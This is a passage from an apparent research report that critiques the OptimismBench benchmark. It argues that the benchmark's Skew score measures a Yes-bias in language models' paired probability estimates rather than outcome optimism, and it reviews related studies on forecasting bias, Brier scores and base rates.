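In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the Skew formula to two other tasks. In the first, each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. Skew was +5.5 for Mistral Large and negative for the other six models, from −13.2 for GLM-4.5-Air to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B. In the second, each model rated how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were, and Skew was positive for all seven, from +16.2 to +42.3. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models are cautious when they recommend and optimistic when they weigh opportunities against risks.

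A simpler explanation is that these ratings don't have to add up to 100. In one scenario, the question is whether a council should approve a bike lane plan in its current form or shelve it for further study. An adviser who would prefer to approve an amended plan could reasonably give 20 to the first option and 10 to the second, for a Skew of −70. A cautious adviser might instead give 20 to approval and 80 to further study, for a Skew of zero. A new business can also have both large opportunities and large risks. Ratings of 80 and 70 give a Skew of +50 without implying that the opportunities outweigh the risks by that much.

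The change of sign is therefore not evidence that a model's bias reverses between tasks. To test for caution, a researcher could subtract the rating for the action from the rating for the alternative and compare the difference with a standard for good advice.

### Where the text and the appendix disagree

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Task on risks and opportunities | Two ratings from 0 to 100 | A list of three factors, each marked positive, negative or neutral |
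| Share of the variation in Skew due to model, scenario and domain | 35.3%, 24.2%, 3.7% | 38.6%, 20.0%, 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's average estimates for success and failure | 57.3 and 55.8 in one place, 56.7 and 56.4 in another | 57.3 and 55.8 |
| Effect of dropping answers of 50 | Under 0.5 points for most models | Up to 1.3 points |
| Runs per question in the main test | 10 in one place, 5 to 10 in another | 5 for five of the models |

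None of these differences changes the sign of a score in the main comparison. The first is the most serious because the Skew formula needs two ratings, which a list of three factors cannot provide. It is therefore unclear how Cho and Koshiyama obtained the scores for that task.

The appendix also describes its standard deviations as variation between repeated answers to the same item, but they fit the reported intervals only if they describe variation between scenarios. For GPT-5.4, a standard deviation of 7.0 across 60 scenarios gives a half-width of 1.96 × 7.0 / √60 ≈ 1.8, which matches the reported interval.

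### Tests on other models and questions

No replication of OptimismBench seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but three studies from September and October used related methods on other models.

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model a share's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. They asked fourteen questions, including the opposite of each event, each in a separate session. Like Paleka and colleagues, they measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee, so their results do not show whether Anthropic's newer models still give answers that add up to less than 100.

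If a model's answers for an event and its opposite add up to 1 + δ, a trader who splits one unit of stake equally between bets against the two is certain to gain δ / 2. GPT-OSS-120B allowed an average profit of only 0.0021 over all possible combinations of bets, so the sum of each such pair of answers can have differed from 100% by at most about 0.4 points on average. Yet the same model had a Skew of +6.3 on OptimismBench. The share-price prompt contains data from which a model can count how often each range occurred, which makes it more like the control items than like the clothing store. A model's Skew on vague scenarios may therefore be a poor predictor of its forecasts from data.

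The sign of the Skew can also depend on how researchers obtain the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions about whether a given label applied to a text and whether it did not. The average Skew was +5.4 points when the model stated its probabilities, and −26.4 when the researchers used the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" instead. With the token probabilities, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs.

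Li and colleagues also show how to check whether random variation could explain the inconsistency. They sent every question twice to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. From the differences between repeats, they estimated that a consistent model with the same amount of variation would miss 100% by 1.3 points on average, while Jev missed it by 6.4.

The third study, *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Jin, 2026), found that the probabilities a model gave for a claim and its opposite could add up to more or less than 100%, depending on the information in the prompt. Imel and Jin simulated a network of agents, each run by a small Qwen3-4B model, that repeatedly estimated the probability of a claim after seeing their own previous estimate and their neighbours'. For the opposite claim, Imel and Jin subtracted these earlier estimates from 100%, so that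 the prompt contained the same information. The paired answers added up to 118% on average, but to 89% when the prompt also included an official source about the claim.

Imel and Jin also tested 48 real claims that fact-checkers had judged. The average Skew was +35 points for claims that the evidence supported and +2 for claims that it refuted. Imel and Jin used a different chat version of Qwen3-4B from the one in OptimismBench, which may explain part of the contrast with the Skew of −15.5 reported there. However, the change within Imel and Jin's simulation came from the same model answering about the same claims.

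## Separating optimism from a habit of giving high numbers

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic when its answers about success and failure add up to more than 100. But the sum doesn't depend on which answer is larger, so a model that gives failure the higher probability can count as just as optimistic as one that gives success the higher probability. Suppose one model gives the clothing store's online channel a 70% chance of becoming profitable and a 45% chance of not becoming profitable. Its Skew is 70 + 45 − 100 = +15. Another model that gives 45% for profit and 70% against also has a Skew of +15.

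For the same reason, swapping the labels "success" and "failure" in all 60 scenarios would leave every model's Skew unchanged, whereas a measure of outcome optimism would change sign, because an estimate that was too high for a good outcome would now be too high for a bad one.

In an example from the paper's abstract, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The answers add up to 85, so the Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic under the paper's definition. Yet few people would call a 15% chance of failure a pessimistic estimate for a startup.

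### Two errors in each pair of answers

Let p be the real chance of the good outcome, g the model's outcome optimism and a its Yes-bias, with g and a in percentage points. Outcome optimism raises the answer about success (s⁺) and lowers the answer about failure (s⁻), while Yes-bias raises both:

s⁺ = 100p + g + a

s⁻ = 100(1 − p) − g + a

Adding and subtracting these gives

s⁺ + s⁻ − 100 = 2a

s⁺ − s⁻ = 100(2p − 1) + 2g

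Skew is therefore twice the Yes-bias, and outcome optimism cancels out of it. Outcome optimism affects only the difference between the answers, which also depends on the real chance of success, p. Unless the researcher knows p, a large difference could mean either that the model is optimistic or that success is likely.

Any two errors can be split this way, so splitting a single pair requires no assumption about how models work. Errors of +12 and −2, for example, give a = 5 and g = 7. A researcher does make an assumption by treating a and g as stable properties of a model that will also appear on other questions. A constant shift can't hold near the ends of the scale, for instance, because a 3% forecast can't fall by five points.

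A researcher can remove the Yes-bias by averaging the answer about success with 100 minus the answer about failure:

(s⁺ + 100 − s⁻) / 2 = 100p + g

For the startup, this average is (70 + 85) / 2 = 77.5. The model therefore has a No-bias of 7.5 points, and it is optimistic about the startup if the real chance of success is below 77.5%.

Researchers who use language models as judges do something similar, because a model that compares two texts may favour whichever comes first. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes asking for the comparison in both orders and averaging the first probability with 1 minus the second. For forecasts, this correction makes Skew zero but leaves all the outcome optimism, so a Skew of zero is not evidence that a model's forecasts are free of optimism.

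Averaging doesn't remove the effect of hedging either. If the real chance of success is 20% and a model answers 30% for success and 70% for failure, g is +10. If the real chance is 80% and the model answers 70% for success and 30% for failure, g is −10. Hedging can therefore look like optimism when success is unlikely and pessimism when it is likely, so a test needs both kinds of case to distinguish hedging from optimism or pessimism.

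### Recalculating the scores of six models

Cho and Koshiyama report separate success and failure averages for six of their models. The last two columns below are calculated from those averages and do not appear in the paper.

| | Skew | Average answer for success | Average answer for failure | Success minus failure | Average with Yes-bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | 57.3 | 55.8 | +1.5 | 50.8 |
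| GPT-5.4 | +9.7 | 54.2 | 55.5 | −1.3 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | 49.8 | 56.4 | −6.6 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.0 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +2.6 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +3.8 | 48.1 | 55.6 | −7.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −5.5 | 47.3 |

All six models were given the same scenarios, so the real chances cancel when we compare two models. The gap between two models in the last column is therefore the gap in their outcome optimism. Flash's average is five points above Pro's, so Flash is five points more optimistic.

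By this measure, Haiku and Pro are at least as pessimistic about outcomes as Sonnet. Yet the benchmark classifies them as optimistic because their Skew is positive, while Sonnet is one of the two models it classifies as pessimistic. Sonnet differs from them in giving lower numbers for both success and failure. Across the six models, Yes-bias, which is half of Skew, has a range of about ten points, compared with about five for outcome optimism.

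These figures come from a pilot with five runs per question, and the paper gives no intervals. The differences of about a point between Haiku, Pro and Sonnet could easily be random variation, so the table doesn't show that Haiku or Pro is more pessimistic than Sonnet. The real probabilities also cancel only approximately, because dropping answers of exactly 50 affected some models far more than others. Using the paper's other pair of averages for GPT-5.4-mini would reduce that model's difference from +1.5 to +0.3.

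Cho and Koshiyama noticed part of the problem. They split Skew into each average's distance from 50 and conclude that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from "joint inflation", which this report calls a Yes-bias, and not from directional optimism. They reserve the term "classical optimism" for models that average above 50 on success and below 50 on failure, and none of the six does. Haiku and Pro have the opposite pattern, which Cho and Koshiyama classify as pessimism, although Haiku's average for success is only 0.2 points below 50. Yet the paper also describes both models as moderately optimistic.

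### Why 50 is not a neutral starting point

Measuring each average from 50 assumes that the good outcomes in the scenarios would happen half the time. Cho and Koshiyama write that Sonnet "does not overestimate risks; it underestimates opportunities", because its average is 6.6 points below 50 for success and only 1.1 below 50 for failure. The conclusion changes with the assumed chance of success:

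| If the real average chance of success is | Sonnet's error on success | Sonnet's error on failure | Outcome optimism (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −6.6 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| 45% | −1.6 | −6.1 | +2.3 |
| 40% | +3.4 | −11.1 | +7.3 |

If the real average were 45%, Sonnet's main error would be underestimating failure, and at 40% it would also overestimate success. The scenarios' intended range of 20% to 80% doesn't imply an average of 50%. All six models would be optimistic about outcomes if the real average were 40%, and pessimistic if it were 60%. Without data on actual outcomes, the benchmark can compare the models' outcome optimism but can't show whether any of them is optimistic.

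The same limit applies to the comparison of base and chat models. Gemma-2-2b's Skew rose by 53.5 points after further training, so its answers rose by almost 27 points on average. This is a large change in Yes-bias, but it doesn't show whether the chat version predicts better outcomes for the people in the scenarios.

### Why both answers might be too high

One possible source of Yes-bias is the way a forecaster weighs the event in the question against its alternative. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people judge an event by the strength of the evidence for it, which they call its support:

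judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

If passing an exam has a support of 6 and failing has a support of 4, the probabilities are 6/10 and 4/10. Reversing the question only changes which support is the numerator, so the original theory predicts that the two answers add up to 100% and that Yes-bias is zero. It predicts sums above 100% only for three or more possibilities, because people give a vague "anything else" less support than the total they would give its parts separately.

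In later experiments with people, Idson, Krantz and colleagues (*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*) found that pairs can sum to more or less than 100%. They extended the theory to allow unequal processing of the two hypotheses. As a simple illustration, suppose the alternative gets only three quarters of its normal weight. The chance of passing becomes 6 / (6 + 3) = 67% and the chance of failing 4 / (4 + 4.5) = 47%, for a sum of 114%. If the alternative instead gets a third more weight than normal, the answers are 53% and 33%, for a sum of 86%. This unequal weighting produces a Yes-bias or a No-bias without any preference for good outcomes.

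The way people answer also affects how much attention they pay to the alternative. Windschitl argues in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does Not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* that asking for a number makes people divide a 100-point scale between the two possibilities, so their answers are more likely to add up to 100. This fits a result from Li and colleagues, who found that Qwen3.8-27B's sums were much closer to 100% when they asked it to state probabilities than when they used its token probabilities. But OptimismBench also uses stated probabilities, and its models' sums still miss 100% by up to 17 points.

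There is little evidence so far that support theory itself describes language models. Li and colleagues asked two models for the probability of each of three labels, exactly one of which was correct. The theory predicts that the three probabilities will add up to more than 100%. On average, those from Jev, the commercial model, added up to 114%, but Qwen's did not exceed 100%. Neither model gave an event a higher probability when the question listed its parts, which the theory also predicts.

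Models may also give high numbers because of how they interpret probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher numbers to these words than people do, even to negative ones like "unlikely". If a model's reasoning describes passing as likely and failing as unlikely, and the model then converts both words into numbers that are too high, the two numbers could add up to more than 100.

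### Acquiescence and the word "No"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, on nine tasks based on legal texts. A neutral question offered two options, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. Yes-or-no versions asked whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether the model disagrees that it is valid.

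In English, 31% to 203% more answers rejected the statement when a plain Yes/No question replaced the neutral question. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "No", whether it means agreement or disagreement, and don't acquiesce. No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish.

The published counts for the "disagree" question don't support this conclusion. Answering No to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means accepting that the clause is valid. But Braun compares the number of No answers to this question with the number of neutral answers that *rejected* the statement. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the statement 2,915 times under the neutral question, so consistent answers would have included 2,915 Noes to the "disagree" question, but it gave only 1,390. The other four models also gave fewer Noes than consistency requires.

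The "agree" and "disagree" questions form a complementary pair, so we can apply the Skew formula to Braun's counts. If a model answers consistently, its shares of Yes answers to the two questions add up to 100%.

| English texts | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27b | 75% | 53% | 128% |
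| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

By this calculation, four of the five models have a Yes-bias and GPT-4o has almost none. Compared with the neutral question, all five also lean towards rejecting the statement, answering No when asked whether they agree and Yes when asked whether they disagree. Some of this may come from confusion over the word "disagree", or from a preference for the first option in the neutral question.

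*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Yes/No questions with multiple-choice questions that test the same knowledge. It reports that models tend more towards negative answers in the Yes/No format, and attributes this to the form of the answer, not its meaning. Without a reversed version of each question, though, it is hard to tell a preference for the word "No" from a preference for rejecting statements.

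The direction of the bias also differs between models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short inference problems, such as whether "Savir must be at the party" implies that Savir will probably be there. They asked whether each conclusion holds and, separately, whether it does not. Their bias score is the accuracy on questions where Yes is correct minus the accuracy on questions where No is correct. When every answer is Yes or No, this score equals the share of Yes answers to a question plus the share of Yes answers to its opposite, minus 1. It is therefore the same as Skew, but calculated from answers instead of probabilities.

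The scores ranged from −0.66 to +0.84, with fifteen models leaning towards Yes and fourteen towards No. Three of the models are also in OptimismBench's main comparison, and all three have the opposite sign there:

| | Bias in Yes/No answers, in points | Skew in probability estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +10 | −7.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −34 | +13.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −32 | +6.3 |

A model's preference for Yes or No in logic problems is therefore a poor predictor of its Yes-bias in forecasts. The tests differ in many ways. For example, Hasan and colleagues switched off or reduced the models' reasoning where they could.

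They also found that the wording of a negative question can change the answers. Sonnet answered Yes to 23.5% of questions that began with phrases such as "Is it incorrect that...?" but to 84.5% of those with openings such as "Is it not correct that...?". In English, the second form can sound like an invitation to agree. Complementary pairs should therefore attach the "not" to the event, as in OptimismBench's question about the probability that a student does not pass.

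### Changing who benefits

To isolate outcome optimism, a researcher can keep the event and the question the same and change only whether the event is good for the people concerned. Suppose that either firm A or firm B will win a contract. In one conversation, a model advises firm A and estimates the chance that A wins. In another, it has the same facts but advises firm B, and it again estimates the chance that A wins. Its answers are

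adviser to A: 100p + g + a

adviser to B: 100p − g + a

The difference between the two answers is 2g, because the real chance and the Yes-bias both cancel. If the answers are 58% and 50%, outcome optimism (g) is four points, and the researcher doesn't need to know who won. Hedging cancels too, since the real chance is the same both times.

Advising firm A may also draw attention to it, and attention alone can raise an estimate. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup results*, promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next football match. Participants gave their team a higher chance of winning than did people who would be paid if its opponent won. A follow-up that offered no money and merely described one team as "of special interest" found an effect of very similar size, so the first result may have come from attention rather than wishful thinking. A test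 of language models needs the same control, a version that makes firm A prominent without giving anyone a stake in its success.

Flattery could raise g in this design too, since an adviser may tell clients what they want to hear. Cho and Koshiyama ruled this out after testing scenarios about "you" or "a close friend". But if they measured the effect on Skew, the test couldn't have detected flattery, because telling a user that success is five points more likely and failure five points less likely leaves Skew unchanged.

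Sports fans' forecasts suit this design naturally, since a win for one team is a loss for the other. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) followed football fans through a season and found that their forecasts for their preferred teams were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. The study used variation in fans' preferred teams and in the matchups to show that desire contributed to the optimism. This result is stronger than most. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the research on people and found limited evidence that wanting an outcome raises its estimated probability.

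*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examines models' forecasts for prediction markets on battlefield events, and compares forecasts based on English-language sources with forecasts based on Ukrainian military sources. It measures the mean signed error, counting a successful offensive as 1. If Yes always means a successful offensive, a Yes-bias raises this number just as much as an exaggerated belief in offensives does. Comparing the same model's forecasts across sources avoids this problem, because a constant Yes-bias cancels out. But that comparison measures the influence of the sources, not whether the model's forecasts lean toward the outcome that is good for one side.

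### Known chances with the stakes swapped

In games of chance, the researcher can know p exactly. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours. In four experiments, the estimates were no higher when that colour brought a gain than when it brought a loss.

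To adapt this test for a language model, a researcher could show it a long list of past draws and ask for the chance that the next bead is red, making red worth a gain in one version and an equal loss in the other. The model would then have to estimate a chance that the researcher already knows. Telling the model that 40% of the beads are red probably won't work, because it can repeat the number, as the models did with the rates stated in OptimismBench's control items.

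Some studies of language models use parts of this design. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) presented models with 50:50 gambles and asked how each outcome would feel, or whether they would choose the gamble over a sure amount. When models rated outcomes one at a time, they gave gains more weight than equal losses, the reverse of the pattern in people. This gap between gains and losses largely disappeared in their choices. Both tasks test how models value outcomes, not how likely they judge them to be, so they don't measure outcome optimism.

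*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests optimism with both good and bad events. The model estimates how likely an abstract person is to face a situation, then how likely the model itself is to face it. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels a constant Yes-bias. But the real chances may differ between a person and a language model, and for many events it is unclear what the model's own chance would mean. The test also measures the model's optimism about itself, and a model could lack this optimism but still give shop owners over-hopeful advice.

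*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning and found that models without an assigned persona did not reproduce the human tendency to reason towards a preferred conclusion. This is indirect evidence against wishful thinking as a cause of outcome optimism in models, but they could still have learned over-hopeful estimates from text. No study seems to have measured outcome optimism in language models' probability estimates by keeping the event fixed and changing who gains from it.

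### Resolved questions about good and bad outcomes

Once questions have resolved, a researcher can compare the mean signed error for good outcomes, a + g, with the mean signed error for bad ones, a − g. Half their sum is the Yes-bias, a, and half their difference is the outcome optimism, g.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, made such a comparison for human forecasters. They studied 6,150 markets in which users of Manifold, a play-money betting site, asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices implied that 49.4% of the events would happen, but 45.0% did. For markets about outside events, made by other users, the gap was only 0.9 points.

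The overpricing did not appear in markets about outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill. This is evidence against both a pure Yes-bias, which would have made those prices too high, and pure outcome optimism, which would have made them too low. If the error was about 4.4 points for wanted outcomes and zero for unwanted ones, the formulas give a Yes-bias and an outcome optimism of 2.2 points each. Chen and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory, and wanted and unwanted events may also differ in how common they are.

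That last difference matters because of hedging. If most of the good outcomes in a test are unlikely and most of the bad ones are likely, a forecaster who stays too close to 50% will appear optimistic. The logistic fit can separate the three errors if it includes a term for desirability:

logit P(Yes) = α + γ × v + β × logit(forecast)

As before, v is +1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one. α measures Yes-bias and β measures hedging. When β is near 1, a negative γ indicates outcome optimism, because good outcomes happen less often than bad ones with the same forecast. The fit works only if the test includes both good and bad outcomes at both high and low forecasts.

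Outcome optimism also takes more data to measure than Yes-bias, because the outcome cancels from the sum of the errors in a complementary pair but not from their difference. Sixty scenarios are enough to measure Skew to within a few points, while detecting five points of outcome optimism from resolved pairs takes about 500 independent events at a typical level of noise.

Existing tests could often be extended with little extra work. Fezzi's questions about cancer trials couldn't separate a No-bias from pessimism, but they could if the model were also asked for the probability that each trial would *not* be completed. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of completion were 9.6 points too low on average, and 24.6% of the trials were not completed. An average answer of about 34% to the added question would mean that the model was pessimistic about the trials, while an average of about 15% would mean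 that it gave low numbers to whatever the question described.

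## How the choice of questions hides or creates bias

A set of questions can hide a bias completely. The clearest published case is *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, in which Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2, an old Google language model whose training data ended in July 2022. Their questions came from GleanGen, an internal prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees trade a play currency. They removed the questions about Google and set the forecast date at 1 August 2022, when 78 of the questions in their main set were open. In the basic prompt, they described the event, gave the deadline and the number of days left, and asked for a probability. They compared the model's answers with the market's probabilities on the same day.

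### A No-bias that improved the score

PaLM 2 beat the market, with a Brier score of 0.1221 against 0.1334. More elaborate prompts, which had the model look for base rates, argue both sides or read news headlines, all produced worse scores than the basic one. Pratt and colleagues suspected that the model simply tended to give low probabilities, which improves the score when most of the events in question do not happen.

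The paper does not state how many of the 78 events happened, but its tables imply the answer. The market scored 0.2592 on the events that happened and 0.0901 on those that didn't. If r is the share that happened, then

0.2592r + 0.0901(1 − r) = 0.1334

which gives r = 25.6%, or 20 of the 78. (The scores of three of the model's prompts imply 19 or slightly more, a small mismatch in the tables.)

PaLM 2's average forecast was 25.3%, which put its mean signed error close to zero, so it had almost no bias by this measure. The market's average of 32.8% was seven points too high. The researchers then reworded every question to ask about the opposite outcome, for example whether a candidate does *not* become president.

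| | Original questions | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 25.3% | 60.4% |
| Share that resolved Yes | 25.6% | 74.4% |
| Mean signed error | −0.4 | −14.0 |
| Part due to No-bias | −7.2 | −7.2 |
| Remaining part | +6.8 | −6.8 |

The two average forecasts add up to about 86% instead of 100%, so PaLM 2's forecasts were on average 7.2 points too low on both the original and the reversed questions. On the original questions, an error of almost the same size in the other direction cancelled this. Hedging could have caused that second error, since most of the events did not happen. It may also have been luck, since the market's average was about as high as PaLM 2's with the No-bias removed, and the standard error with 78 questions is about four points.

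The No-bias was invisible, and it also improved the model's score. Adding 7.2 points to every original forecast would have removed the bias but worsened the Brier score by about 0.005, nearly half of the model's lead over the market.

On the reversed questions, the Brier score was 0.1814, far worse than 0.1221. The average error of 14 points accounts for only a third of that increase. The rest arose because the model was also worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones when the question contained a "not".

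PaLM 2's estimates must have contained some information about which events were more likely, because a forecaster who answered 25.6% every time would have scored 0.191. Pratt and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the basic prompt did well because of the model's low numbers and not its forecasting ability.

They also asked for forecasts with and without a written rationale, and the forecasts with one were consistently higher. They think this explains why the elaborate prompts scored worse. Higher forecasts improve the score on events that happened and worsen it on events that didn't. The explanation therefore fits two of the prompts well, since breaking the event into steps and averaging several expert personas both had this effect. It does not fit the base-rate prompt, which scored worse on both groups. PaLM 2 is far behind current models, so the direction of its bias is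 weak evidence about theirs, but a bias measured with one prompt may still not hold for another.

### Why the outcome-weighted Brier score is not a remedy

Pratt and colleagues introduced the Weighted Brier Score to avoid rewarding low forecasts. It averages the Brier score on questions that resolved Yes with the Brier score on questions that resolved No. This reverses the ranking, so the market (0.1746) does better than PaLM 2's basic prompt (0.1955).

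However, the weighted score is not proper on the original questions, because forecasters can improve it by giving probabilities they do not believe. Let π be the share of questions that resolved Yes. Each Yes question then counts in proportion to 1/π and each No question in proportion to 1/(1 − π). For an event with a true chance p and a forecast f, the expected penalty is proportional to

(p/π)(1 − f)² + ((1 − p)/(1 − π))f²

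Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the forecast with the lowest expected penalty:

f = (p/π) / (p/π + (1 − p)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.256, the forecast that scores best is 24% for an event with a 10% chance, 50% for one with a 25.6% chance, and 74% for one with a 50% chance. The score therefore rewards a Yes-bias, because forecasters do best by adding about 1.07 to the log-odds of every honest forecast.

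The market's forecasts were seven points higher than the model's on average, so this score favoured the market for the same kind of reason that the ordinary score had favoured the model. The new ranking therefore doesn't show that the market's forecasts were better. Subtracting the market's average error from its forecasts would improve its ordinary Brier score from 0.1334 to 0.1282. That is still slightly worse than the model's score, but with 78 questions a gap that small is probably noise.

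The two separate scores are still worth reporting, because they show where a forecaster loses points. But keeping a proper score and changing the questions is a better way to find a directional bias.

### Which side the question asks about

Forecasting questions usually ask whether something will change. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) shows a sample of questions from ForecastBench, including whether Ukraine would regain control over Crimea before the end of 2024 and whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year. For both, No means that things stay as they are. The sample's questions from data series ask whether a value, such as an average interest rate or the temperature at a French airport, will have gone up. If every such question asks about a rise, a bias toward Yes looks the same as a belief that such values tend to rise.

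A benchmark that asks each question only once can toss a coin to decide whether to ask about the event or its opposite. About half the questions then resolve Yes, whatever the events are, so hedging no longer shifts the expected mean error. For PaLM 2, the expected mean signed error would have been −7.2, halfway between −0.4 and −14.0 and equal to the No-bias. The opposite must cover every other outcome. "Will the rate have fallen?" is not the opposite of "Will the rate have risen?", because the rate may stay the same.

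Writing the reversed questions takes little work. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an opposite for each ForecastBench question, and a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news answered both. The paper reports an average squared error of 0.047 for these pairs. If that is the squared difference between the sum of the two answers and 1, the sums were typically about 22 percentage points above or below 100%. Squaring removes the sign, so the figure doesn't show whether the forecaster leaned towards Yes or No.

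The question also has to specify which probability the model should give. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models for a Yes or No answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then scored the confidence as the probability of Yes. In one of their examples, the answer is No with a confidence of 0.34, which looks like a probability of Yes. In another, the answer is No with a confidence of 0.85, which looks like confidence in No.

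Their results suggest this happened often. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.34. KalshiBench seems to have had the same problem, which can make a model that mostly answers No look biased toward Yes. Asking for "the probability that the event happens" avoids the problem.

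### The mix of base rates

Base rates vary enough between real question sets that hedging alone can look like a Yes-bias on one set and a No-bias on another. The last column below shows the mean signed error of a forecaster who knows the true chances but moves every forecast a fifth of the way towards 50%.

| Questions | Resolved Yes | Error from hedging alone |
|---|---|---|
| GleanGen questions open on 1 August 2022 | 26% | +4.9 points |
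| Recent Polymarket questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | about 32% | +3.7 |
| KalshiBench | 40% | +2.0 |
| Manifold markets about outside events | 42% | +1.6 |
| A set with equal numbers of Yes and No | 50% | 0 |
| Fezzi's newer cancer trials | 75% | −5.1 |

The 32% is calculated from a Brier score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* says only that the outcomes are not balanced, but it reports a score of 0.216 for a forecaster who always gives the base rate. That score equals r(1 − r), where r is the base rate, so r is either 32% or 68%, and 32% is much more likely for prediction markets. The same calculation gives about 37% for the benchmark's older questions. A change in a model's average error between the old and new questions could therefore come partly from the difference in base rates.

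Karkar and Chopra balanced their 150 questions by topic, with 25 each from areas such as politics, sport and finance, but did not balance or report the outcomes. Readers therefore can't compare an average forecast with the base rate, overall or by topic.

The measured bias also depends on how much weight each kind of question gets. The ForecastBench test set that Yuan and colleagues used has 243 questions from markets and 1,344 from data series, and the benchmark gives the two groups equal weight. If a model's estimates were ten points too high on the market questions and two points too low on the data-series questions, its mean signed error would be +4 points with the groups weighted equally, but about −0.2 points with every question weighted equally. Reporting the error for each group separately avoids having to choose a weighting.

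### A balanced test of scientific evidence

Researchers can also get a base rate of 50% by selecting equal numbers of questions with Yes and No answers. Unlike reversing half the questions at random, this changes which forecasts are correct.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a test with a 50% base rate from published biology data. Each question states a hypothesis, for example that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from other experiments and estimates the probability that a held-out experiment supports the hypothesis. The questions cover the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

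| | AUC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B, answering directly | 0.66 | 0.334 | 0.31 |
| The same Qwen3 model after training | 0.77 | 0.193 | 0.03 |
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could clearly rank the hypotheses, yet both had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always says 50%. The table's calibration error, a smoothed version of ECE on P(Yes), has no sign, but the paper's calibration plots show that the forecasts were too low. If they were too low everywhere, the two models' average forecasts were about 24% and 26%, when half the hypotheses had support. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but in this report's terms it is a No-bias. Hedging can't explain it, because the base rate is 50%.

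However, the selection of questions may explain much of it. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and a gene is essential to a cell line in 9.7% of cases. The data on genetic variants come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings. Claude's calibration error was 33 points for drug effects and 31 for gene essentiality, but only 8 for genetic variants.

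Selecting equal numbers of Yes and No questions reweights the data in the same way that the weighted Brier score reweights the penalties, so the formula for that score shows how large this effect can be. With π = 0.097, a hypothesis that has a 20% chance of being true in the original data has a 70% chance in the balanced set. If a model correctly assigns 20% to such hypotheses in a laboratory, its estimates would appear 50 percentage points too low on the test. This is a rough guide because the researchers also excluded some genes and measurements.

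If the models' error came only from assuming the natural base rate, telling them to start from a 50% chance should remove it. Igoe and colleagues tried this, and it improved calibration modestly but made the ranking worse. Either the unusual base rate was not the only cause, or the models could not use the instruction properly.

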